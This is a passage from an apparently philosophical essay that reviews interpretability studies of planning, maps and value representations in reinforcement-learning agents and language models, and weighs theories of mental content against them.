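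The first agent's final memory therefore contains information about the house that can guide an agent, and in this experiment it guided the second one. The first agent never used that final memory for another journey, because its episode ended when it reached the goal. It must have used its memory along the way, since it failed without one, but it may not have used it as a map. It might have relied mostly on simpler information, such as whether it had just hit something, which a linear probe could read from the memory with 98% accuracy.

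The task did affect what the memory kept. The researchers recovered an agent's past positions less accurately when those positions were part of a detour. They found no conclusive evidence of floor plans in the memories of agents with a depth camera. They suggest that agents build maps only when the task has no easier solution.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a model-free agent that plays the game well and solves more levels if it has to stand still for a few steps first. Each of the three layers in its network keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board.

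The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would step onto it again and from which side, and whether it would push a box off it and in which direction. They scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. For the four directions in which a box can move, probes that used a three-by-three patch of the network's second layer scored 0.93 to 0.94, while probes that used the same patch of the visible board scored 0.40 to 0.42. The network had therefore computed information about future box moves that a simple readout couldn't get from the board.

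To test whether the agent used this information, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activity for squares on the short route, and its weights for the right direction to the first square of the long route:

g′ = g + wₖ

An intervention counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. The test used 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for a box's route, and was repeated with weights from untrained probes.

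| Route and weights | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The untrained weights also worked fairly often, so some of the effect probably comes from disturbing the network. But disturbance is a poor explanation for the results in another set of levels, where the agent always failed because it pushed the nearest box onto a target and blocked a corridor. It could solve most of these levels if it stood still first. When the researchers instead wrote the right step or push into its plan, it solved levels it would otherwise have failed.

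In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) located the plan more precisely in a similar agent. The agent's network has 96 channels, each holding one number for each square, and they identified 59 of these as carrying the planned paths. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels explains only part of the difference, because erasing the stored values in 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the rate by 41.3%.

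These studies show a correlation, a causal role inside the network and an effect on action. After an intervention, the researchers saw the plan change, and the agent then carried out the new plan. A defender of action-based theories can still accept this result, because the probes read the agent's own future behaviour. When the researchers inserted a prediction that would otherwise have been false, the agent made it true by acting on it. We would expect this of a state with directive content, whereas a purely descriptive state would have become false.

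But the plan also depends on information about the environment. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the weights between path channels encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a transition model. The network uses these weights to extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, stopping at obstacles. When the researchers multiplied the weights by 1.4, an agent trained on 10×10 boards could solve a 40×40 level. The weights therefore contribute to many different plans.

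### Changing one thing in a scene

Researchers can also change an agent's input without changing its network. Naderi, Akherati and Chen did this in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), using Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and small rewards or penalties when its health changes. Besides its policy, the agent has a critic, a network that estimates value. During training, the critic's estimates help update the policy.

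To collect a diamond, the agent needs an iron pickaxe. One test took 3,483 scenes from just before the agent collected its first diamond in an episode and compared each with versions lacking the pickaxe, the diamond, or both. The critic gave the original scene the highest value in 95.61% of cases. A similar test with iron and a stone pickaxe came out as expected in 87.67% of cases. The critic also valued a ripe plant, which the agent can eat for a reward, above an unripe one in 99.31% of cases.

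The rest of each scene stayed the same, so the critic's estimate depends on the combination of diamond and pickaxe. This is causal evidence of how the input affects the estimate. It does not identify an internal state that represents whether the diamond can be collected, because many different networks could produce the same estimates.

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic has an implicit world model. But a critic could pass their tests without having one in the engineer's sense. For example, it could pass the diamond test by learning that a reward usually comes soon when a diamond is in view and the agent has an iron pickaxe.

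The tests don't show that the agent acts on the critic's estimate either, because the policy chooses the moves and doesn't use that estimate. In 69% of the recorded episodes, the agent walked into lava, which ends the episode without the penalty for losing health. The critic's estimate was negative just beforehand in about 72% of those cases. But the policy could have learned to enter the lava from the same rewards that made the estimate negative, so the correlation doesn't show that a low estimate causes the agent to enter it.

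Changing the input can also fail to reveal information the agent carries. If we swap the signs in L and R, the six-room agent makes the same move and computes the same value as before. Its second number changes, but we can see this only by inspecting its internal state.

### Values that agents do not follow

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for decisions in which an agent has the right information but makes the wrong choice. They tested three fairly small open-weight language models without training them for the tasks. In one task, the model had to reach a goal on a 5×5 grid with hidden obstacles, and its prompt listed every cell it had seen so far. In the other, it had to buy a product in a simulated web shop.

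The researchers trained linear probes to rank the available actions by value. On the grid, they defined value by the length of the remaining route, given the known obstacles. In the shop, they estimated it from the average reward over 40 continuations. On the grid, only the probe was right in 34.2% to 58.3% of decisions, depending on the model, and only the model was right in at most 1.8%. In the shop, only the probe was right in 39.8% to 43.9% of decisions, and only the model was right in at most 12.7%.

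The probes, unlike the models, had learned from the correct rankings, so a probe might do some of the comparing of actions itself. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap on the grid, because the probes were also accurate there when a known obstacle forced a detour and simple distance was misleading. The models had probably computed something close to the length of the route.

Luo and colleagues then tried to make the models follow these values. Pushing the activity in the direction that the probe had found had little consistent effect. A different edit worked better. They compared pairs of situations with different values, such as the same map with one cell blocked or free, and fitted a matrix B to predict the change in activity from the change in value:

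Δh ≈ B Δv

Adding the change in activity that corresponded to raising one action's value relative to another's shifted the models' preferences, mostly in the later layers. In the grid task, the weakest model's success rate rose from 14% to 30%, and the other two gained 6 and 9 percentage points.

This is evidence that changes associated with value can influence action. But blocking a cell changes more than the values of moves, so the edit may work partly by changing how the model represents obstacles. In many decisions, the models did not follow information that the probes found, but they may have used the same information in decisions where they chose well.

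An intervention that has no effect is also weak evidence that a network doesn't use some information, since the intervention may be badly designed. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* reports a planned check in which steering a language model's activity should have changed its answers. The steering changed none of 400 answers, so the paper draws no causal conclusion.

Negative results are more informative when another intervention on the same network succeeds. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports such a case in networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Probes could read many features of the task, but removing the directions they found had about as little effect as removing random ones. Replacing whole states had much stronger effects, so the networks clearly depended on their internal states, but not especially on those directions. In *Extracting Algorithms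 in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), a probe could accurately read the relevant probabilities from two language models. The same kinds of intervention that steered one model failed completely in the other, even when the full state was replaced.

### What the theories say about unused states

The six-room agent's second number carries information about the side of G, because the two are correlated, but nothing in the agent has ever depended on that number. On the guidance theory, it therefore has no content. Dretske and Shea, who base content on functions fixed by learning, would agree, because the correlation doesn't explain anything the agent learned to do.

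*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes that a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available where it was printed, but someone who uses it only to find their way does nothing related to the ink, so the map doesn't represent ink for them. The second number fails the conditions in the same way. Yetman doesn't claim that the conditions are necessary, so a state that fails them may still have content.

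The values in Luo and colleagues' models are a different case, because a state that has no effect on one occasion can still be used on others. For example, someone may know that a shop is closed but walk there out of habit. Yetman also distinguishes robust behaviour from successful behaviour. Someone who always holds a map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but they still have a map. If value information regularly affects a model's choices, it can have content even when the model chooses badly.

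On an informational theory, the second number has content even though the agent doesn't use it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that such theories explain why probes matter to questions about mental representation. If representing something is just carrying information about it, a successful probe is direct evidence of representation. But this brings back the disjunction problem. Suppose the lamp in L fails and the second number becomes 1. The agent's behavior gives us no reason to call this an error, because no action fails and no learning corrects the number.

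A researcher who uses the number to track the agent would get a wrong answer, and so could reasonably call it an error. But the researcher is then the consumer, and the number has this content for the researcher. For the agent, "information only" seems the best description. That description doesn't fit every state that has no effect on action, because another part of the agent may use the state. Dreamer, for example, uses the letter on a sign to reconstruct the image.

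### When later training removes a use

Now suppose the agent first trains with one goal in G and another in H. The goal in H requires opposite moves in L and R, so the agent needs to know which side of G it is on, and the part of the network that selects moves learns to use the second number. Engineers then continue training with only the goal in G until no move or value depends on that number. The number still tracks the side of G, and a probe reads it as accurately as before.

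The number has lost its content on the guidance theory but keeps it unchanged on a purely informational theory. Theories that appeal to past learning could support either view. A follower of Millikan can say that the number got its function from its earlier use and keeps it even when unused. But Dretske's account explains a behaviour that the agent has learned, and later training has undone that behaviour. Shea's theory faces a similar question, because the correlation helped to explain success at a task that the agent no longer performs. If a function lasts only as long as training maintains it, the content is eventually lost, probably without a sharp boundary.

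If the goal in H returns, the agent may relearn its old behaviour quickly, because it only has to reconnect the second number to its moves. Fast relearning shows that the information survived, but not whether the number's history still gives it content, since an agent that had the same number by accident, and had never used it, could learn just as quickly.

The critic in Crafter is a better case for content from past use. During training, its estimates helped to shape the policy, and the rewards that followed corrected them. Both processes stopped when the researchers froze the network, and no action depended on the estimates after that. Yet if the critic gives a scene a value of 3 and the agent can expect a return of only 1 from there, it is natural to say the estimate is too high. Theories that appeal to past learning can explain why, because training gave the estimates a function they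 could perform well or badly. The guidance theory has difficulty with the critic even during training, because the fixed rule that updates the policy probably doesn't count as an action.
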